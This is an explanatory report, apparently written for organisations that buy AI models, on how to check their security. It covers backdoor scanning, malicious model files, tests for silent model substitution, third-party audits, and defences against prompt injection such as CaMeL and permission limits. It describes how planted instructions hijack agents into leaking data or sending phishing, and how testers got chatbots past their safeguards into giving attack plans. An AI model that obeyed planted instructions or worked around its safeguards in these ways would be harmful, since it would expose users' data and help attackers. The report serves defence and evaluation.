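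*LLM Forensics* (2026) likewise separated triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion weights, but the researchers already knew the triggers. They also found that the internal signals that best revealed a trigger did not always control the behaviour that followed, so switching off those signals may leave the backdoor working.

According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, Microsoft's scanner does not repair the models it flags, so the buyer's main option is to discard them. All these methods also require the model's weights. The housing office rents its assistant and doesn't have the weights, so it can only ask the vendor whether anyone has scanned the model, with which tool and on which version.

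### Model files that run code

A downloaded model can harm the buyer's computer as soon as it is loaded. Many older model files use pickle, the Python programming language's standard way of saving data. A pickle file contains instructions that Python carries out on loading, and an attacker can add instructions that install malware or take control of the computer.

In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported finding two models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of AI models, whose files opened a connection that let an outsider send commands to the user's machine. Hugging Face's scanner missed them because their makers had compressed the files in an unusual format. The files were also damaged partway through, but the malicious instructions ran before the loading program reached the damage.

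The safetensors format avoids this problem because it stores only the weights, with their names and dimensions. A buyer should prefer it and refuse any model that needs extra code from the same download page to run, unless somebody has reviewed that code. Weights stored in safetensors can still contain a backdoor.

Buyers can use three further checks to establish where a file came from:

| Check | How it works | What it leaves open |
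|---|---|---|
| Checksum | A program computes a short fingerprint of the file, which changes if even one bit differs from the original | An attacker who replaces the file may also replace the checksum published beside it |
| Signature | The vendor seals the fingerprint with a secret key, and the buyer verifies it with the vendor's public key | The vendor may have signed a model that was already backdoored |
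| Provenance record | The vendor lists the original model, the training data, the code and each later change, ideally with a signature | The list may be incomplete, and the buyer can rarely inspect the data |

A vendor that had unknowingly trained a model on 250 poisoned documents would sign it in good faith. The signature would still protect the buyer against later tampering with the file. If researchers discover that a dataset contained poison, the buyer can check the provenance record to see whether the vendor trained the model on that dataset.

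Popular models also circulate in versions that volunteers have compressed or fine-tuned. The vendor's signature doesn't cover these, so the buyer has to trust the volunteer as well. It is safer to download the original from the vendor's account, get the checksum from a separate source and open the file first on an isolated machine. The buyer can then record the checksum and check the file against it each time the model starts, which would reveal tampering on the buyer's own servers.

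### Has the service changed the model?

A buyer that rents a model has no file to check. The company running the service may switch to a new version, compress the model by storing each weight with fewer digits to cut costs, or send some requests to a different model when demand is high. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that such changes can be innocent but may still affect a model's safety.

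Comparing single answers doesn't reveal much, because a model usually words its reply differently each time. Even with the random variation turned off, Cai and colleagues never got the same output from a commercial service as from their own copy of the model in 100 queries. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare whole samples of answers:

1. Choose about 25 prompts and collect ten answers to each from a trusted source, such as the published weights running on the tester's own machine.
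2. Collect ten answers to each prompt from the service, with the same settings.
3. Measure how similar the answers are within each sample and between the two samples.
4. Mix all the answers, divide them at random into two new samples and repeat the measurement, for instance 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of these random splits show as large a difference as the real one, conclude that the service differs.

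The test measures similarity by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. The difference between the samples is:

average similarity within sample 1 + average similarity within sample 2 − 2 × average similarity between the samples

Suppose the trusted model answers a prompt with "rent is due Monday" and "rent is due Friday", which agree in three positions. The service answers "please pay by Monday" and "please pay by Friday", which also agree in three. Of the four pairs that combine one answer from each sample, two agree in one position and two in none, an average of 0.5. The difference is 3 + 3 − 2 × 0.5 = 5. If the same model had produced both samples, the three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to zero.

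With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it typically detected a change 77.4% of the time. The changes included compression and hidden watermarks in the text. The test nearly always detected a swap to a different family of models, but it detected swaps between some Llama models only about 75% of the time. It mostly missed slight compression, which halves the number of digits.

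Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies that rented out Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 of them differed from Meta's published weights. Each test cost less than $1. One company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different vendor's model. The test cannot show why a service differs, and a faulty setting could have the same effect as a swap. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose services all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say the company learned of the research only when it was published.

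### When only some answers come from another model

The test is much weaker if the service replaces only some of the answers. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of answers from a compressed model and 80% from the original, the test flagged the mix about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest service. With smaller models, it detected compression less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the compressed version. That is far below Gao and colleagues' median, so a buyer should measure the test's power on its own prompts before relying on it.

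Cai and colleagues also tested classifiers trained to tell a compressed model's text from the original's, but these were right only about half the time, no better than chance. They also tried asking the model for its name, but this revealed at most the model family, and a hidden instruction could make it give a false name. Compression hardly changed scores on public tests. Llama 3 70B answered 78.2% of one set of knowledge questions correctly before compression and 77.8% after. A dishonest service could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

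*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian et al., 2026) describes a test for partial replacement that requires a local copy of the model the service claims to run. The test uses the copy to calculate how surprising each answer is and how surprising the copy's own text would be on average. If the average is 120 with a standard deviation of 10, an answer that scores 155 is 3.5 standard deviations too high. After adjusting for settings that shift all the answers together, such as the degree of randomness, the test counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too high.

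In one set-up, the test flagged a service when more than 5 of 200 answers were that unusual. If a service replaces 10% of its answers, about 20 of the 200 come from the substitute, so the test flags the service if at least six of those are that unusual. The table shows how often the test detected the substitution when 10% of the answers supposedly from Qwen3.8-27B came from another model, with settings an ordinary user would have.

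| Substitute | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 41% | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows that a larger sample does not always help. Answers from the developer's platform stood out so little that the test would have missed them almost entirely even if they had replaced a quarter of all the answers.

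Mei and colleagues also checked 26 services that they took to be honest, and none set off a false alarm in more than 6.9% of trials. They judged honesty from the companies' documentation and a short check of one setting, so they could not be sure. They had to raise the threshold for every test to avoid false alarms on honest services with unusual settings. At the higher thresholds, adapted versions of Gao and colleagues' test and of a rank-based test had no power to detect 10% replacement with short answers. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the rank-based test typically compares each answer from the service with 100 from a local copy. Mei and colleagues work for TokenRhythm Technologies and adapted the competing tests themselves, so an independent comparison would be welcome.

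Their test treats several forms of compression as legitimate, and services using heavily compressed models passed it when answers were short. A buyer worried about compression would need a different test. If the service returns the probability of each word, the buyer can compare these values with those from a local copy. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software-only method. However, few services return complete values, and a dishonest provider could return genuine values only for requests it suspects are tests.

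Secure hardware could offer a more direct check. Some recent processors have a sealed area that can certify which program and weights are running inside it. In Cai and colleagues' trial with a small model, using this hardware reduced tokens per second by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with only one. The vendor has to offer the service, though, and the certificate doesn't show whether the model has a backdoor.

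### A repeat test for the housing office

The housing office rents a closed model, so it has no trusted copy to compare against. Gao and colleagues suggest that a buyer in this position use the service's earlier answers as the reference. The test then shows whether the model has changed since those answers were collected. It can't show whether the vendor was serving the promised model at that point, and it can't detect a backdoor that was already there, because the reference answers would come from the same backdoored model.

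The office should collect its reference answers in the same week as its first attack tests, so that both come from the same version of the model. It could write 100 ordinary enquiries about invented tenants and collect ten answers to each on two different days. Comparing the two days shows how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. The enquiries should resemble the office's real work, since Gao and colleagues found more deviations with coding and chat tasks than with continuing Wikipedia articles. The office must keep the invented case files and the date given to the assistant the same, or the answers will change for reasons unrelated to the model.

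Each week, the office picks 25 of the enquiries at random and collects ten new answers to each. It should send the enquiries at varying times through the account it uses for daily work, because a test account may receive a different version. Varying the enquiries also makes the test harder for the vendor to recognise.

A weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise two or three false alarms a year. The office can reduce the number by immediately repeating the test with new answers and acting only if both tests indicate a change. If the two tests were independent, a double false alarm would occur about once in eight years. In practice it will be more frequent, because both tests use the same reference sample. If each test detects a real change 77% of the time, both will detect it 60% of the time in a given week, and the chance of catching a lasting change within four weeks is about 97%.

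An alarm means the answers have changed, but the new version may be more secure than the old one. The office has to rerun its attacks to find out. It also needs to run them when no alarm has gone off, since a vendor could loosen a filter without affecting ordinary replies about rent. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar combination for audits of AI companies: thorough reviews at intervals, extra reviews after major changes and automatic monitoring in between.

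| When | What the office runs |
|---|---|
| Every week | The comparison of ordinary answers, 250 in all |
| Every three months | The private list of known attacks, and a new search for attacks that work |
| After a confirmed alarm or a vendor's notice of a change | The same attack tests, if possible before the new version goes live |
| After a change of its own, such as a new tool or document source | Attacks through the new route, then the private list |

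The list of attacks has to be long enough to detect a change. If the success rate doubles from 4% to 8%, separate runs of 300 attacks before and after the change will detect it only about 54% of the time, while runs of 600 will detect it about 83% of the time. Using the same attacks in both runs usually improves detection, as it does when comparing two vendors. For the worst outcomes, such as disclosing a hidden address, a single new success is enough reason to investigate.

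The insurer has an easier task with its classifiers. It can store 1,000 photographs with the labels and scores they received, and resubmit the photographs every week. Many classifiers involve no random choice, so even a few changed scores suggest a new model or new preprocessing. The insurer should include some photographs close to the boundary between "repairable" and "write-off", where a small change in the model is most likely to alter the label.

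Whenever the office accepts a new version, it should collect new reference answers and keep the old ones, with the dates, settings and any version number the service reported. If an attack succeeds months later, these records can help show which version was running and whether an update introduced the weakness.

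## Can assessments by outsiders stand in for the vendor's?

A buyer such as a housing office cannot run an attack contest with hundreds of participants, but it can read the results of one. Government institutes, independent evaluators, academic researchers and other buyers all test AI models, and some have access that ordinary customers don't. Their findings can help a buyer choose a model and decide which attacks to try first. However, these testers seldom cover the model version, filters and tools the buyer will use, and they rarely list the attacks that succeeded or report whether the vendor's fixes worked.

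### Who tests, and what they can see

| Tester | Access | What it publishes | Fit with the buyer's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Some models before release, by agreement with the vendor; otherwise public services or downloaded weights | Selected findings and advice on test methods | Useful for comparing models, but leaves out the buyer's documents and tools |
| Independent evaluators admitted by a vendor | Whatever the contract grants, often for a few days | Usually a summary, which the vendor may influence | Often concerns dangerous abilities more than attacks on a customer's product |
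| Academic researchers | The ordinary interface, or open weights | Methods and success rates, often with code | Simulated workplaces, and models that vendors may since have replaced |
| Other buyers | Their own copy of the product | Almost nothing | Close, if they use the same product in the same way |

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, CAISI, has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. Since 2025 it has focused on national security, including possible backdoors in foreign models. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence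 Training* (2026).

Private evaluators tend to specialise. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue their own goals, METR measures how much substantial work a model can do, and Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity. A vendor needs such findings to decide whether a model is safe to release, but the housing office wants to know whether a stranger's email can make its assistant disclose a tenant's address, which a report on covert goals may not cover.

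According to a summary by Hurel and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives outside assessors three tasks: confirming that the vendor's evaluations are sound, testing its claims with independent methods, and supplying skills or staff it lacks. The Forum says this work complements the vendor's testing and does not replace it. Outsiders also depend on the vendor for access. Brundage and colleagues point out that vendors usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that vendors can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

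Academic researchers usually don't need such a contract and publish more detail, but they often test small open models or commercial ones that are out of date by the time a buyer reads the paper. Other buyers have the most relevant experience but the least reason to share it. For example, the weakness in bunq's assistant became public through the security company that found it.

### What government evaluations have measured

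In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The comparison used 19 benchmarks, some of which measured security. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports two results on adversarial robustness, both for R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

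To test agent hijacking, CAISI gave agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment and planted malicious instructions where the agents would encounter them. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on the leading American models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details. To test jailbreaking, CAISI sent the models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak technique. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

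A buyer needs the underlying rates as well as the ratio. A twelvefold difference could mean 6% against 0.5% or 60% against 5%, and a buyer that might accept a 6% rate would hardly accept 60%. The buyer also needs to know which version was tested. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, not through the vendor's service. The result therefore applies to a buyer that downloads the model and adds no filters, but it may be too pessimistic for one that rents the model from a company that screens requests.

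CAISI also had a political task. The White House had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Secretary of Commerce presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". That is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere. *Security Stress Test*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, offers some in its account of attacks on a later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model refused every harmful request made directly, but low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time. A public jailbreak written for its predecessor still worked unchanged. Before signing a contract, a buyer can easily run the same kind of check by trying old public attacks on the new version.

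The second evaluation with published figures is the agent-hijacking contest in which attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Gray Swan ran it, the UK institute sponsored it and helped design the scenarios, and CAISI contributed to the analysis method. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that call tools, 15 coding agents, and 8 agents that operate a computer screen. In most scenarios, a language model scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, including how well the answer hid the attack. The attack counted as successful only if every score was above 7.

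Dziemian and colleagues report that the contest's organisers switched off extended reasoning for most models, to be fair to those that lack it, but left it on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2. Attackers had their highest success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the setting may explain part of the gap between it and other models. Buyers who turn reasoning on for a model that had it switched off are using a configuration the contest did not test.

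Participants also chose which of the anonymised models to attack. This could have distorted the ranking, but most models attracted between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear relationship with the success rate. The ranking is therefore reasonable evidence for comparing the models of late 2025, though a buyer today would need an updated one.

A later CAISI assessment shows that a model can do well on one kind of security and badly on another. CAISI found the Chinese model GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than other Chinese open models it had evaluated, but found that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI added that anyone who hosts an open model can circumvent its safeguards, however well they resist jailbreaks. This is a serious problem for a government worried about misuse, but it matters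 less to the housing office, because a fraudster who writes to the assistant cannot retrain the copy on the office's server.

### GAO's covert test of four chatbots

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok conducted that spring. All four gave detailed information that could help someone plan and carry out a violent or economically damaging attack. Their safeguards intervened during the tests, but investigators got past them with common techniques and obtained usable plans from each platform in less than 12 hours. The developers did not know about the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

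A buyer should conclude that neither a well-known vendor nor an initial refusal guarantees that a model will keep refusing a persistent user. A buyer that offers the public a chatbot built on one of these models needs to set its own limits on what the chatbot discusses and test those limits over long conversations. The findings do not help a buyer choose among the four vendors. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO agreed it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the tests did not support comparisons.

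The vendors say their products have improved since the tests. OpenAI took the requests that had produced 325 responses, reran them on GPT-6 Astra, and generally got more refusals and safer answers, but IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) notes that the report contains no independent check of this. Rerunning old requests is also a fixed-list test, so it doesn't show how the new model would do against investigators who adapted to it.

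### How much confidence an audit deserves

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine the leading AI companies much as accountants examine a company's books. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which indicate how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information than AAL-1, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at company-wide risks. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

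In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level reached in existing practice. They recommended it as a baseline for all of the most capable models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. A buyer that receives an audit report should therefore assume that much of it relies on the vendor's claims, unless the auditor explains how it verified them.

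Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for testers. They believe these levels match the three standards that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models gives for the "appropriate" access it promises evaluators.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit | Standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | "Best practice" |
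| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results | "More innovative" |

If they are right, "best practice" is the lowest of the three standards. A vendor could truthfully say it gave outside testers access in line with best practice even if those testers had only sent inputs and read outputs.

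An assessment can rank high on one scale and low on the other. A tester with the weights and full documentation has AL3 access, but learns little about how the company handles reports of prompt injection if it spends a week measuring one dangerous ability. An auditor who interviews staff and reads internal records may learn a lot about that without attacking the model. The housing office should ask for both kinds of information, and for the list of risks the assessor examined. Brundage and colleagues group risks into deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects. Jailbreaks fit under misuse, but prompt injection could fall under several headings, and an audit could easily give it little attention.

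Audits go out of date just as a buyer's own tests do, sometimes within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include its assumptions and expire automatically when one of them fails. Suppose an auditor finds in March that an assistant resists instructions planted in email, and in May the vendor lets the assistant search the web. The finding about email may still hold if the model and filters are the same, but it doesn't cover hostile web pages. The auditor's conclusions about staff training would probably still hold.

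### Letting testers in safely

Vendors often say that deeper access would put their models at risk. To make that claim specific enough to address, Hurel and colleagues, writing for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, identify seven security risks of giving outsiders access: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, manipulation of it, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that lasts longer than it should. They rate how serious each risk is for six kinds of access, from sending queries to using the vendor's computing infrastructure.

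For each risk, the framework proposes technical, procedural or contractual controls and assigns them to the developer, the evaluator or both. The principles come from ordinary computer security. Testers should get only the access they need, for a limited time, and the vendor should plan for an intruder getting in anyway. For example, the vendor could give the housing office's hired tester an account that expires after four weeks, records every query, and shows which filter blocked an attack but not the filter's exact threshold.

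Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that give evaluators deeper access by letting them run some white-box analyses while the weights stay with the vendor. Sealed hardware could protect both sides' secrets, but it still requires all parties to be online at the same time. Cryptographic methods must become more efficient before anyone can use them reliably on large models.

The RUSI framework has limits as a guide for buyers. It drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all, and its severity ratings are expert judgements that the researchers call indicative. Google supported the project and people from AI companies took part, so vendors' concerns were well represented. The framework covers evaluation companies and independent researchers testing closed models, but not open models or models with niche uses. Even so, it makes a vendor's flat refusal on security grounds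 harder to justify, because the vendor can now say which of the seven risks it means and why the matching controls would not be enough.

### Who pays the assessor

An assessor that depends on a vendor for its fees has a reason to be lenient, since it could lose the next contract if its report is harsh. ProPublica has reported on this conflict in cloud security, where companies pay the assessors who examine them. Similar financial ties exist in AI. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the AI developer Reflection is co-sponsoring, with other developers, the contest in which people attack its own model. Several contributors to Brundage and colleagues' paper work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI, which could gain business if auditing spread.

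There are reasonable arguments for having the vendor pay the assessor. One assessment can serve thousands of customers, none of whom would fund it alone. The assessor needs access to the vendor's files whoever pays, and the vendor is more likely to give that access to an assessor it has hired. Listed companies also pay their own financial auditors. An assessor that passes weak products risks its reputation and any accreditation it has.

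The defence works only if someone can catch a lenient assessor. In American finance, a public oversight board inspects the auditors of listed companies, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that could revoke assessors' accreditation. They would also require assessors to disclose financial ties, standardise their contracts so that vendors cannot shop for favourable terms, and make staff wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay for assessments.

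A buyer that sees only a certificate can't judge how strict the assessor was. It can ask who chose the assessor, who set the scope, whether the vendor could change the report, and whether the assessor found anything serious. An assessor that published an embarrassing result about a paying client deserves more trust than one whose clients have all passed. A buyer that pays for the test has more control, but the vendor still decides how much access the assessor gets.

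### What audit laws may let buyers read

Some states are starting to require audits by law. Illinois SB 315 provides for them from 2028, so a company choosing a model before then will have no such audit to read. After that, how much it learns will depend on who may see the reports and what the auditors examine. An auditor could confirm that a vendor follows its safety policy, including a rule to look for jailbreaks before each release, without disclosing how many jailbreaks worked.

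Brundage and colleagues, who strongly support auditing, propose that full reports go to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Customers and other readers would get a summary or a redacted version. The housing office might learn from such a summary that its vendor's model had known weaknesses in handling outside documents, but the summary would probably not contain the attack texts the office needs to check its own copy.

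A law that covered only the developers of the most capable models would also not cover the company that built the office's assistant on top of one. Buyers can partly close this gap by contract, for instance by requiring the seller to pass on any audit summary within 30 days and say which findings affect its product. Governments could move faster through their own purchasing. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI, with the strictest rules for uses such as health and defence.

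### Why buyers seldom test together

Many buyers use the same product, so they could share the work of attacking it. Suppose an attack generator produces a working email once in 1,000 tries. A housing office that makes 300 independent tries has a 26% chance of finding one. Twenty offices that each make 300 such tries on the same version, with the same filters and settings, together have a more than 99% chance. If all 6,000 tries fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.05%, compared with 1% after 300 failed tries by one office. The gain is smaller if the offices all try the same few ideas.

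Sharing the cost should make joint testing attractive. If a test costs €30,000 and would save each of twenty offices €5,000 in expected losses, no office will pay for it alone, but a joint test would cost each of them only €1,500. However, each office would save even more if the other nineteen paid and it read the results for free. A trade association can prevent this free-riding by funding the test from members' fees and giving the report only to members.

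Other obstacles are harder to remove. Vendors' terms may forbid customers to share test results, and an office may not want to document a weakness it has to accept. Competitors may not want to reveal to each other how they have set up their assistants. A list of working attacks is also more likely to leak to criminals or to the vendor if twenty organisations hold it.

Public bodies could start more easily, since they do not compete for customers. GAO has urged federal agencies to collect and apply the lessons of their AI purchases. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that evaluates models on data it keeps secret, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. A group of buyers could use the same design by hiring one tester to keep the attacks secret and run them on a copy of the shared product filled with invented records. Members would receive the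 success rates and a description of each weakness, but would see the text of an attack only if they needed it to check a fix. Each housing office would still have to test its own case files, permissions and connected tools.

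## What can a buyer do about a weakness it cannot repair?

Suppose the housing office's tests show that 4% of hostile emails get its assistant to disclose another tenant's record. The office cannot retrain the model because it only rents it. It can limit the damage from a successful attack, press the vendor for a fix, or decide not to use the product.

Even the vendor may be unable to remove the weakness completely. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why on its behalf in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop this by making the database treat everything in the form as data. A language model does not separate instructions from data, because it predicts the next token from all the text it is given, whether that text came from the organisation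 or a stranger. He therefore recommends using ordinary software to limit what the model can do, on the assumption that an attacker may gain full use of the model's tools. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he says, a language model may be the wrong choice for the task.

### Which permission to remove

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of three properties in any one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision. If the housing assistant can load web addresses, it has all three properties, even though staff send the emails.

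| Property to remove | How | Function lost | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | The assistant reads only text written by staff | Answering tenants, which is its main job | Attacks in old emails that staff pasted into case files |
| Private data | The assistant drafts from the email and published policies | Rent balances and repair dates in drafts | False or misleading text in a draft |
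| External communication | No sending tool and no web requests; drafts are plain text | Automatic acknowledgements, and links and images in replies | Staff send a draft that contains another tenant's data |

To stop a hijacked assistant from sending out a case file by itself, the office should remove the assistant's ability to communicate externally. The office has to close every route, including image addresses and calendar invitations. The assistant can still do most of its work.

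Staff could still overlook a stolen address in a draft and send it to the attacker. The office can reduce this risk by limiting the assistant's access to case files. David C cites a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. The case system, not the model, would match the sender's email address to a tenancy and open only that file. A stranger's email would open no file. Since attackers can forge a sender's address, the software should also send replies only to the email address on record.

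The office would no longer get drafts that depend on two households' files, such as one about a leak from the flat upstairs. Staff would have to handle these cases themselves, along with emails from addresses the system does not recognise. If the office owns the case system, it can impose this limit without the vendor's help.

### Separating the reader from the actor

A builder can also split the assistant in two, so that the part that reads a stranger's email cannot use tools. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes six designs of this general kind. In the "action-selector" design, the model only translates a request into one of a few predefined actions and never sees the results. The housing office could have such a model choose among standard replies. An attacker might trigger the wrong reply but could not add a tenant's address to it. In the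 "plan-then-execute" design, the agent fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted text. An attacker then cannot add an action but can still change the content of a planned one, such as the text of a reply.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is meant to close that gap as well. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. Applied to the housing office, the steps would be:

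1. An employee asks for a reply to the latest repair enquiry. A privileged model sees this request and the list of tools, but not the email, and writes a short program for the task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A quarantined model without tools reads the email and returns the requested information, for instance the type of repair.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their restrictions.
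5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or refuses the call. The office's policy might say that text from a case file may go only to staff and to that tenant.

Suppose the email contains an instruction to send another tenant's file to a stranger. The privileged model never reads the instruction, so the program contains no step that sends the file. The tags matter when the attack uses a step already in the program. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply, which the program then sends. Checking the tags prevents this, even though separating the two models does not.

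### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With the policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 18 of 48 ordinary task runs (37.5%), about half as many as without the checks. With the checks off, a few attacks succeeded. In two of these, the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the agent had written a program that could carry out any instruction it found there.

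Garby and colleagues built an agent that can explicitly approve an untrusted value for a particular use. It completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with its checks on, though they had an interest in the comparison because the two systems compete. Attackers succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. Tracking where data comes from is not enough to distinguish an honest payment request from a false one if the user has asked the agent to follow the document's instructions.

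*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) also found that CaMeL made the agent much less useful. On newly generated test cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but the agent with CaMeL completed only 27.5% of its tasks. All the reported percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases. If so, seven attacks succeeded without a defence and one succeeded with CaMeL, which is too few for a precise comparison.

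Tags can also miss information that leaks through the choice of action. For example, a plan might send an urgent acknowledgement only if the private notes mention violence. Anyone who receives the acknowledgement learns that the notes mention violence, even though it quotes nothing from them. CaMeL blocks the simplest version of this leak, but Garby and colleagues found that it misses a version in which the plan first stores the result of that check in a variable and sends the message later.

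The protection can also fail when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes three connected agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read job applicants' records from a database, another coordinated the work, and the third sent messages. An instruction planted in the database reached the messaging agent inside a summary. That agent treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% when the researchers also kept trusted instructions and untrusted data in separate channels. If the housing assistant passes summaries to a second agent that books repairs, the office should test that handover.

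*INFUSE* (2026) had less encouraging results when it adapted CaMeL and Progent, a system that restricts tool calls, to agents that type commands into a computer. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks in tests of five models, with 200 combinations of attack and task for each. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, but a buyer should still attack the finished product and measure how much ordinary work it completes, rather than assume it is safe because the vendor says it uses CaMeL's design.

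An organisation that builds its own agent on a rented model can realistically use CaMeL, but a buyer of a finished assistant would need the seller to rebuild the assistant. The housing office can get much of the same protection with far less work by restricting file access and outgoing connections.

### Human approval

Requiring staff to approve an AI agent's actions can be a weak safeguard, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) shows. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

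Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing human approval with its own automated check. Testers in an artificial project may be less careful than employees with real tenants, and reading a letter differs from approving a computer command. But if the office's staff caught only 13.6% of harmful drafts, their checks would reduce a 4% attack success rate only to 3.5%. The office can measure its staff's catch rate by occasionally adding drafts with an invented tenant's details to the queue, with sending disabled, and counting how many of them the staff stop.

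Asking for approval less often, and giving more information each time, may help. Anthropic's users rejected 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, though many may have rejected a plan for reasons unrelated to security. The housing office could require a separate approval only when a draft uses private case data, and display the draft alongside its recipient and the files the assistant opened. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) cautions that requiring approval before sending does not prevent a leak through another permitted route.

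### What filters add

Filters on incoming emails and on the assistant's drafts are easy to add and can stop crude attacks. In *The Devil is in the Context*, the filter PromptArmor reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 17.5% to 7.5%, and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. Another filter, based on the small language model DeBERTa, let through the same share of attacks, but the agent completed only 40% of its tasks.

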